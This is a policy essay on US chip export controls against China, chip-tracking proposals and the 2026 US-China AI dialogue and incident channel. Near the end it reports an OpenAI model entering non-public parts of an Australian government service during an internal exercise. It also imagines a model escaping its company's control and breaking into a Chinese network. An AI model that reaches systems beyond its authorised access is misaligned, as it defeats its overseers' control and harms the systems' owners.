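In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, mainly to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces. The rule covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower links. A year later Washington dropped the link-speed test and set limits based only on processing power, both in total and relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20 to fit under the new limits.

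The 2023 rules also applied to Chinese companies abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chip exports to almost everywhere. The Trump administration announced that May that it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office. This left some confusion about the older restrictions. Quartz (2026) reported concern that Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell generation, through subsidiaries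 in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the older requirement, from 2023, had applied all along.

The Trump administration dropped the worldwide rule and repeatedly changed its policy on direct sales to China. It restricted the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. In December, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

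The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned this into a rule in January. Officials now review licence applications case by case for chips up to about the level of the H200, and normally refuse them for anything stronger. A chip's processing power score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limits are 21,000 for this score and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth, or how fast the chip can read and write its memory.

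| Nvidia chip | Processing score | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Licence for a buyer in China under the January rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | About 8,000 | Normally refused |

The conditions are strict. A chip's sales to China can't exceed half its sales to customers in the United States, and a laboratory in the United States must test each shipment first. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, so the testing brings them through American customs. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the government collects its 25% there, as a tariff.

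The Chinese buyer must also check its customers and block unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The application has to list remote users from eight places, including Iran and North Korea. Washington was offering Chinese companies good chips partly on condition that they watched who else used them, which is quite close to the partnership Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind. But this arrangement covers only American chips and doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

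Hardly anyone is using the offer now. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences, though it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

### The rule before the summit

On 16 November 2026, as Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the administration released a new rule that took effect on the 19th, the day the two were due to meet. It limits the renting of chips to Chinese companies, wherever the datacentre is, closing a route that had not required smuggling. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the long gap before Washington replaced the AI Diffusion Rule had let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips flow to datacentres used by Chinese AI companies.

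The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sold to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports the transactions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tougher licensing. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media.

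Trump often announces technology measures against Beijing shortly before meeting its leaders, according to a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times. But domestic pressure may have influenced the timing as much as the negotiations with Beijing did. Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia over a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips, and reporters had accused the Commerce Department of ignoring smuggling. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, a task that would normally have fallen to Commerce.

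For joint tracking, the five-country requirement matters more than the timing. A licence application records who has which chips in the places where smugglers are most active, and that record would also help find chips that had gone to a terrorist group. Washington is building something close to the first stage of the system that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, but is doing so to keep chips from China.

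### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would take tracking further. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Laiba Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clause, which would require the Commerce Department to ensure, within a year of passage, that exported AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted them to "destinations of concern".

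Commerce could choose a datacentre inspection, a company statement or signals from the chip itself, so the mechanism need not be location verification, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A signed reply from the chip is much harder to fake than a company statement, because a company that lies on its licence application will lie in its statement too.

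Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that the inspection clause calls for "periodic" audits, which could give owners advance notice and time to move servers in or out. Nuclear inspectors rely on short notice for this reason. Commerce could fix the problem in its own regulations by choosing random dates.

Companies on both sides of the argument have money at stake. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet citing NBC News, reports that three companies that develop tracking technology wrote to Congress in support of the bill, saying that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. The semiconductor industry's trade association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, fears that the bill will reduce their exports.

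As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved adding it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) calls this his first sign of support. Faisal reports that his was the last approval the bill's backers needed.

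The same package would include two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. Congress would therefore create America's first general system for tracking AI chips in the same law that cut China off from the best ones.

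### Where smuggled chips go

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports, online listings and accounts from people in the trade.

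Court cases give firmer numbers, but only for smugglers who were caught. In November 2025, American prosecutors charged four people with sending 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The next month, they announced a guilty plea in a Texas case involving at least $160 million in H100s and H200s. Sputnik reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion in American servers and AI technology to China. That sum would buy about 80,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

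Huang, whom Nvidia's board had reinstated, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers took Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In the reported exchange, he did not estimate how many chips had been smuggled. He said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

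Huang was more guarded about Megaspeed. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, after Megaspeed blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. The Justice Department is also investigating. Nvidia is unlikely to notice when a small reseller loses sixteen chips if it can't establish where a major customer's chips went.

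*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that Scott also complained about Chinese developers who remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The senators were worried about Chinese companies and the Chinese military, and rogue actors hardly came up in the debate.

All the American prosecutions above concern chips bound for China, and none alleges that a terrorist group bought any. They show that Chinese companies buy most smuggled chips, probably because Chinese AI companies have the money and engineers to use them by the thousand. But the cases also reflect where investigators look, so they are poor evidence that rogue actors buy none. A terrorist group's sixteen chips would have been worth about one five-thousandth as much as the chips in the March 2026 case, and a purchase that small might never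 attract a prosecutor's attention.

### Why Beijing distrusts a tracked chip

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' remarks that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

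The accusation suited Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, but the underlying worry was reasonable. As its supporters say, a location check doesn't need an off-switch, but a buyer can't easily confirm that a chip doesn't have one. Nvidia also writes the chips' built-in software and can update it, so a Chinese official would have to assume that a future American law could order the company to add something worse.

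American practice gave Beijing another reason for suspicion. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The devices were in the packaging or the servers, not in the chips, and police track suspected contraband in much the same way. Still, tracking shipments in secret is a poor start for a government trying to persuade another that its tracking is open and limited.

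Beijing has continued to object. In July 2026, after senators moved to put the three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, into the defence bill, Beijing denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing has little reason to separate the Chip Security Act from the bans, since the act's purpose is to make them work.

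The two governments also quarrel over distillation, which can move AI capabilities across borders without any chips. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended the technique as standard practice.

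The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Newsroom America's *U.S. Closes Loophole on Chinese Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites a Reuters report that China is using distillation more to work around the chip controls.

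The dispute is bad for joint denial because AI companies are where terrorists are easiest to stop. An American company that finds a network of fake accounts sending millions of questions would ideally warn Chinese companies in case the same people try to use their models. At present, it would probably suspect a Chinese company of running the accounts. It would also worry that explaining how it caught them would help the next distiller hide.

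### Do the controls spoil the chance of cooperation?

Many people would conclude that Washington must choose between restricting China's chip supply and tracking chips jointly with China. As long as the restrictions last, every improvement in tracking reduces the supply of smuggled chips to Chinese companies, so Beijing would lose by helping. The rogue attack that tracking would prevent is uncertain and may mainly harm others.

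The controls may also make rogue actors harder to find, because they support a large smuggling trade in which small purchases can go unnoticed. In an invented example, smugglers divert 1,000 batches of chips a year, 990 to Chinese companies and 10 to rogue actors, and investigators can trace only 100. If investigators can't tell the batches apart in advance, they will find one of the ten on average. If legal sales to China cut the smuggling to Chinese companies by 90%, smugglers would divert only 109 batches, and investigators would find about nine of the ten. Good intelligence would help investigators choose which batches to trace, but having fewer to check would still help.

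Fear of China is also the reason Washington funds chip tracking. Congress is about to require security checks on exported chips because it wants to keep them from Chinese companies and the Chinese military. It showed little urgency about terrorists obtaining sixteen processors. If Washington ended its chip controls on China, investigators would have less smuggling to sort through, but probably also fewer staff, fewer records and no Chip Security Act.

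Supporters can also argue that the controls give Washington something to trade. Salib wants the United States to threaten throttling to get a deal on the pace of AI, and the same approach might work for tracking. Washington could offer Chinese companies H200s, or eventually Blackwells, if Beijing kept a proper chip register and acted against anyone who supplied a rogue actor. The January rule already makes chip sales conditional on customer checks, so this would extend a bargain that exists on paper.

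Chinese companies want American chips more than their government wants them to have any. The companies pay smugglers' prices for the chips, yet in 2025 officials told them to avoid the H20 even when they could buy it legally. Withholding chips puts pressure on DeepSeek and Alibaba, but the promise to track chips jointly would have to come from Beijing, which may accept a few more years of scarcity to build up Huawei.

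Leverage also requires someone with the authority to make the offer. Under current rules, the president can approve a sale in exchange for concessions from China. The AI Overwatch Act would forbid Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months regardless of what China did, and would let Congress block other licences. The ban might convince Beijing that Washington is serious, but it would prevent the president from making his best offer while it lasted.

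A third view is that the two policies can run side by side. The Cold War offers some support for this. From 1949 the United States and its allies kept a joint list of strategic goods, including computers, that they wouldn't sell to the Soviet bloc. In June 1977 the Carter administration refused to let an American company sell Moscow a large computer called the Cyber 76. Less than two months later Brezhnev warned Carter about South Africa's nuclear test site in the Kalahari. The American embargo on advanced technology evidently didn't keep Soviet leaders from trying to prevent a South African nuclear test.

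The parallel is flawed because the superpowers jointly denied other countries nuclear weapons, while the Americans denied Moscow computers. Tracking uranium in Africa didn't help the Americans find smuggled computers in Moscow. With AI chips, both policies apply to the same product, and often to the same reseller in Malaysia.

### Two registers instead of one

Separate national registers might reduce this overlap. Washington and Beijing would each record the AI chips that their own companies export, including serial numbers, buyers and locations in third countries. Neither would show its register to the other, and the arrangement would not cover chips inside the United States or China.

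The two governments would share a short list of forbidden recipients. It could begin with the terrorist groups that the UN Security Council already sanctions, and could plausibly include North Korea. In December 2017 China voted for Security Council Resolution 2397, which bans sales to North Korea of goods in the customs categories for machinery and electrical equipment, including computers and chips, so Beijing would be agreeing to enforce a rule it had already accepted. Iran would have to stay off the list, at least at first.

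Suppose twenty Huawei chips stop responding at a datacentre in Egypt. Beijing asks the Egyptian government to inspect and learns that a front company for a listed terrorist group has taken them. It gives Washington the company's name and the chips' serial numbers. Washington can then freeze the company's dollar accounts and ask American cloud providers to close its accounts, without either side learning anything about the other's datacentres.

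The same procedure works less well for American chips. If 100 Nvidia chips disappear in Malaysia, they have most likely gone to China, so Washington won't want to alert Beijing while its investigators are still tracing them. If it does ask for help, Beijing may suspect a trick to find out where Chinese companies keep smuggled chips. Washington would therefore have to keep each warning narrow, naming a listed recipient and giving some evidence without asking where any chip in China was.

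Washington's hardest concession would concern Huawei. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American export law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. Beijing won't report that a customer in Cairo has lost some Ascend chips if Washington might then punish the customer for having bought them. American officials would have to promise not to use such reports against buyers. They could keep competing with Huawei for every contract, but they would be accepting its exports as a normal trade that somebody ought to supervise.

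Beijing would have to start tracking finished chips, which its proposed export rules don't cover. For quick results, it would need to put location checks like those it denounced in 2025 into Chinese chips sold to foreign buyers. Egyptian officials might then ask Huawei the same questions that the Chinese regulator asked Nvidia. Beijing would also have to punish Chinese traders who supplied North Korea, and tolerate American tracking in third countries even though that tracking also catches chips on their way to China.

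The plan's main attraction is that either government could make most of these changes without waiting for the other. A register of American exports, for example, is useful to Washington even if Beijing does nothing. Neither side has to trust the other with much, so a broken promise would do little harm. But the plan requires so little of each government that it might not achieve much. A government that wanted to overlook a sale to a friendly buyer could do so without disclosing it.

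Even two good registers would not cover chips smuggled into China. Washington has lost track of them, Beijing never exported them, and their owners have good reason to hide them. Grunewald and Fist's central estimate is that about 140,000 such chips entered China in 2024 alone. If traders resold one in a thousand to rogue actors, those 140 chips would be enough for eight groups to each run one of the best open-weight models.

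Beijing could close most of this gap by registering foreign AI chips inside China without asking how they got there. Owners would have to report any sale, and exporting a chip to a listed recipient would be a serious crime. For this to work, Washington would have to accept a register of illegally exported chips that it could never see. Washington would give up very little in practice, because it can't recover chips from a datacentre in Shenzhen. But senators who want every exported chip tagged to keep it out of China would have to agree that the chips already there may stay.

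## What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI and third parties?

Even two separate registers would require some talks first. The two governments began talking about AI again in 2026. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Washington and Beijing had agreed on little about AI before 2026. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva, mainly to discuss military uses of AI. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.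 Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries (The White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Formal talks on AI risks then stopped until 2026.

### Beijing in May

A new American AI model, Claude Mythos, helped restart the talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found unknown flaws in widely used software, and that the company would not release it to the public. Banks hurried to repair their systems, and officials worried that criminals or terrorists might use such a model to disrupt the financial system.

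On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent doubted the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. Bessent also said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the work and then spread them to the world.

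The official texts contained much less. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports Guo's remarks about developing and governing AI for the common good but does not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

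The leaders named specific third parties on nuclear weapons but not on AI. According to the same American fact sheet, they agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea.

The discussion of chips around the summit was about selling them to China. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was in Beijing, and Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals, which were a matter for the Commerce Department.

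### What the unofficial talks had prepared

Scholars began discussing these risks before the two administrations did. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019, and the Brookings essays on non-state actors came out of it. Meetings like these let people who know their own government well try out ideas that officials aren't ready to propose.

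Just before the May summit, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, warned that AI is giving non-state actors new means of attack, especially in cyberspace and biology. She thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and instead recommended technical exchanges on evaluating model safety, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis, agreed terms, and a way to communicate about incidents. The newsletter aisafetychina summarises her views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Her colleague Sun Chenghao included misuse by terrorists among the risks the two countries should assess together.

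Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set the condition that the two sides exchange test methods and incident reports as equals, and said China wouldn't accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington had defined alone. Her position is hard to reconcile with Bessent's plan to export American practices and values. Cai also warned against using security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and cloud services.

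These proposals concern models and incidents. None of them would have the two governments track chips.

American specialists disagreed about how ambitious the talks should be. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, wanted them to aim for limits on China's AI development and modest limits on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hoped for a crisis mechanism with red lines on subjects such as cyber operations, the theft of models and the use of models by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both plans were too ambitious for governments that trusted each other so little. They proposed that technical experts meet regularly to compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, including help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Under their proposal, neither side would make its safety measures depend on what the other did.

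MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip export controls out of these talks, and so would McGuire, who wants the controls tightened. MacCarthy and Schonander would also avoid pressing China to restrict its open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry and because Washington encourages open models at home. The two governments could still work on making such models safer, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as an unsolved technical problem.

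This is good advice for getting talks started, but it sets aside controls on both chips and downloadable models, which would leave a terrorist group's easiest route open. Suppose American and Chinese experts agreed on a test of whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and a Chinese company's new model failed it. The exchange would not oblige anyone to keep the model's weights off the internet. The test would still be useful if the company withheld them anyway, but the two governments would have agreed only on how to measure the danger.

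### Washington in September

In July, Reuters reported that the first round of talks would take place before Xi's September visit and that Bessent would lead the US side. Triolo expected the officials to settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Asia Times (2026) reported that, according to Chinese state media and commentators, Washington had asked for the talks because it feared it was losing its advantage, and would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

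The two sides held that first dialogue during a round of trade talks shortly before the summit, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Having economic officials in charge instead may avoid the Geneva mismatch. But the same officials argue about tariffs, so it will be difficult to follow MacCarthy and Schonander's advice to keep AI safety separate from those disputes.

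Xi's state visit, from 23 to 25 September, produced the first agreed wording. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical. Both governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Washington expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026".

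The American version uses "super intelligence", or SI, which is the Trump administration's name for all AI, not just AI that far exceeds human abilities. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the term, but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The difference is mostly unimportant, though it could cause confusion on a warning line. If an ordinary chatbot leaked some data and the Americans reported a "super intelligence incident", a Chinese duty officer might reasonably think they had built something extraordinary.

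Neither version of the agreed wording on AI covers non-state actors or chips. The closest Chinese phrase came from the foreign minister, Wang Yi, who said in a briefing that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" (reproduced in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Terrorism would surely count as misuse, but so might fraud, fake videos or another government's military use of AI. The formal list in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) also omits the phrase. The only evidence of an explicit promise to keep powerful models from non-state actors is therefore what Bessent said in May.

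The governments also disagreed about what the dialogue was for. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On 28 September a reporter suggested to Guo that the new arrangement's focus on safety and alerts made it look more American than Chinese. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik.

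Supporters saw value in regular contact itself. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could help keep the relationship stable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. The Cold War consultations on nonproliferation give this view some support, although by then Washington and Moscow had already agreed on what they wanted to prevent.

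### Shenzhen in November

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the two sides to use the next round to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He also hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In September, Trump had agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

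Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. According to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), Trump also announced that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures.

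Beijing's account is more careful. In the official readout, reproduced in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says the two countries "should" coordinate to prevent the security risks of AI and ensure that humans always control it. That wording shows that Xi urged coordination, but not that Trump agreed to it. The same day, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He could consistently reject global rules and accept a few with China. But nobody has listed the minimum guardrails, so they could be anything from shared safety tests to words with no practical effect.

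The next day, Bessent gave one concrete example, saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These standards differ, because a drone that chose and hit a single truck without a human would break the first but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

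This understanding restrains only the two governments, so it does nothing to help them jointly deny computing power to terrorists. It could make deterrence a little safer. A missile strike on a datacentre would clearly be a major military action, so a person would have to order it. But a covert cyberattack on a training run might not count as one, even though under MAIM it would probably come before a missile strike and AI could carry out much of it.

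It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it as of 17 November. Neither government appears to have reported holding it since. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have been the November exchange. If so, it was not the meeting of technical experts that MacCarthy and Schonander had in mind. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and that plan might include more on AI.

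### An alarm without instructions

The incident channel is the most useful thing the two governments have agreed to on AI, but they have explained very little about it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out in September that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes found that the governments still hadn't explained this, or said who would staff the channel or what the side receiving an alert should do.

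According to Bessent, either government would promptly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Stan says the American side had proposed alerts for incidents that count as threats to national security at the talks before the September summit.

A recent case shows how much these words leave open. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence of access to individual records. Washington could reasonably decide that this didn't concern Beijing. But if the model had entered a Chinese government system, Chinese officials might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick warning could have prevented a confrontation.

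The table applies Bessent's description to four invented incidents.

| Incident | Would the description cover it? | What the governments would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| An American company loses control of a model, which breaks into a Chinese network | Yes | How soon Washington must give warning, and whether Beijing will hold off retaliating while it investigates |
| A terrorist group uses a Chinese open-weight model to plan an attack | Perhaps, because a Chinese company made the model | Who would notice, since the company can't monitor copies that people have downloaded |
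| Somebody ruins a Chinese company's training run and leaves a trail to the United States | Perhaps | Whether Beijing can use the channel to ask if Washington did it |
| A thousand AI chips disappear from a datacentre in Malaysia | No, because no model is involved | Whether either government has to report missing chips at all |

The channel is best suited to the first incident, in which one government knows something about its own country's model that the other urgently needs to know. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that without shared criteria for giving notice or a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack in such a case.

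The threshold for reporting incidents will be hard to set. Suppose American officials hear of 500 suspicious AI incidents a year, five of which also endanger China. If they report everything, 99% of their alerts will be useless and the Chinese staff will soon stop taking them seriously. If they wait until they are certain, they may report only two of the five, and too late. A sensible rule would lie in between, and the two governments would have to compare examples to find it. That is a good reason to hold the exercises Xiao recommends.

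A warning can also reveal secrets. If American officials tell Beijing that a criminal gang has used AI to find a flaw in the software that runs power stations, Chinese hackers learn about the flaw. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical information that doesn't expose sensitive details. In this case, Washington might share the addresses of the gang's servers but not the flaw. That would help Chinese companies block the gang but not repair their software.

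### Models, chips and a better example

Washington has done more on its own to keep powerful models from terrorists than it has agreed to do with Beijing, and its measures also exclude China. Anthropic shared Mythos with about 150 organisations in 15 countries to help them strengthen their defences. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. It later lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users.

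Washington has an obvious reason for this, since a model that helps a Chinese bank find flaws to repair could also help Chinese hackers find flaws to exploit. Triolo calls access for China "politically radioactive" in the United States. In November Bessent described America's lead in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Both governments say they want to prevent misuse, but American officials regard China as one of the likely misusers.

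The two countries show no sign of jointly denying chips to third parties. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved after the November meeting. When Bessent discussed chips afterwards, he talked about the limits on what China could buy and how few H200s it had ordered. None of the agreed wording on AI would require either country to record its chip exports, report missing chips or refuse a particular customer.

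The two governments have cooperated much better on drugs. In its list of outcomes from September, China's foreign ministry says that American and Chinese agencies had worked closely on several cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had caught dozens of suspects in the two countries. According to ABC News, the White House welcomed new Chinese export controls on two more fentanyl ingredients. This is a form of joint denial, since the governments have agreed on which substances to control and police in both countries act on the information they share.

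Cooperation on drugs also suggests that a country may help its rival against a danger that mainly threatens the rival. Fentanyl kills far more people in the United States than in China, and Wang Yi insists that China didn't cause the problem. But Beijing had other reasons to help. In 2025 Trump halved a tariff on Chinese goods in return for action on fentanyl. If AI is similar, Beijing might agree to deny chips or models to groups that mainly threaten Americans, but it would want something in return. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this kind of bargain and rule out offering better chips in exchange for limits on open models. They may be right that it would make the talks fail today, but an exchange of best practices is unlikely to lead to arrests.

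### Stability without sabotage

None of the published summit texts endorses mutual sabotage as a basis for stability. Both governments say they want a relationship of "strategic stability", a term nuclear strategists use for a situation in which neither side would gain by striking first. But Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, shows that in May Washington used the term for a set of practical deals and Beijing used it for a doctrine covering the whole relationship.

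Wang Yi's explanation of the doctrine comes close to one of MAIM's aims. He said in September that fairness means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", which would rule out using AI to dominate the world. But he presented this as a principle for two powers on good terms, without a threat to enforce it, and said they should draw on their respective strengths in AI rather than guard against each other. Washington hasn't accepted even that aim. Bessent says keeping the American lead is "of utmost importance".

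Intelligence agencies may be preparing sabotage anyway, as Hendrycks and Khoja assume. In September the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, which would help if one side caught the other tampering with a datacentre. The safer kind of MAIM would require each government to tell the other which AI projects it would attack and how, but neither has publicly done so.
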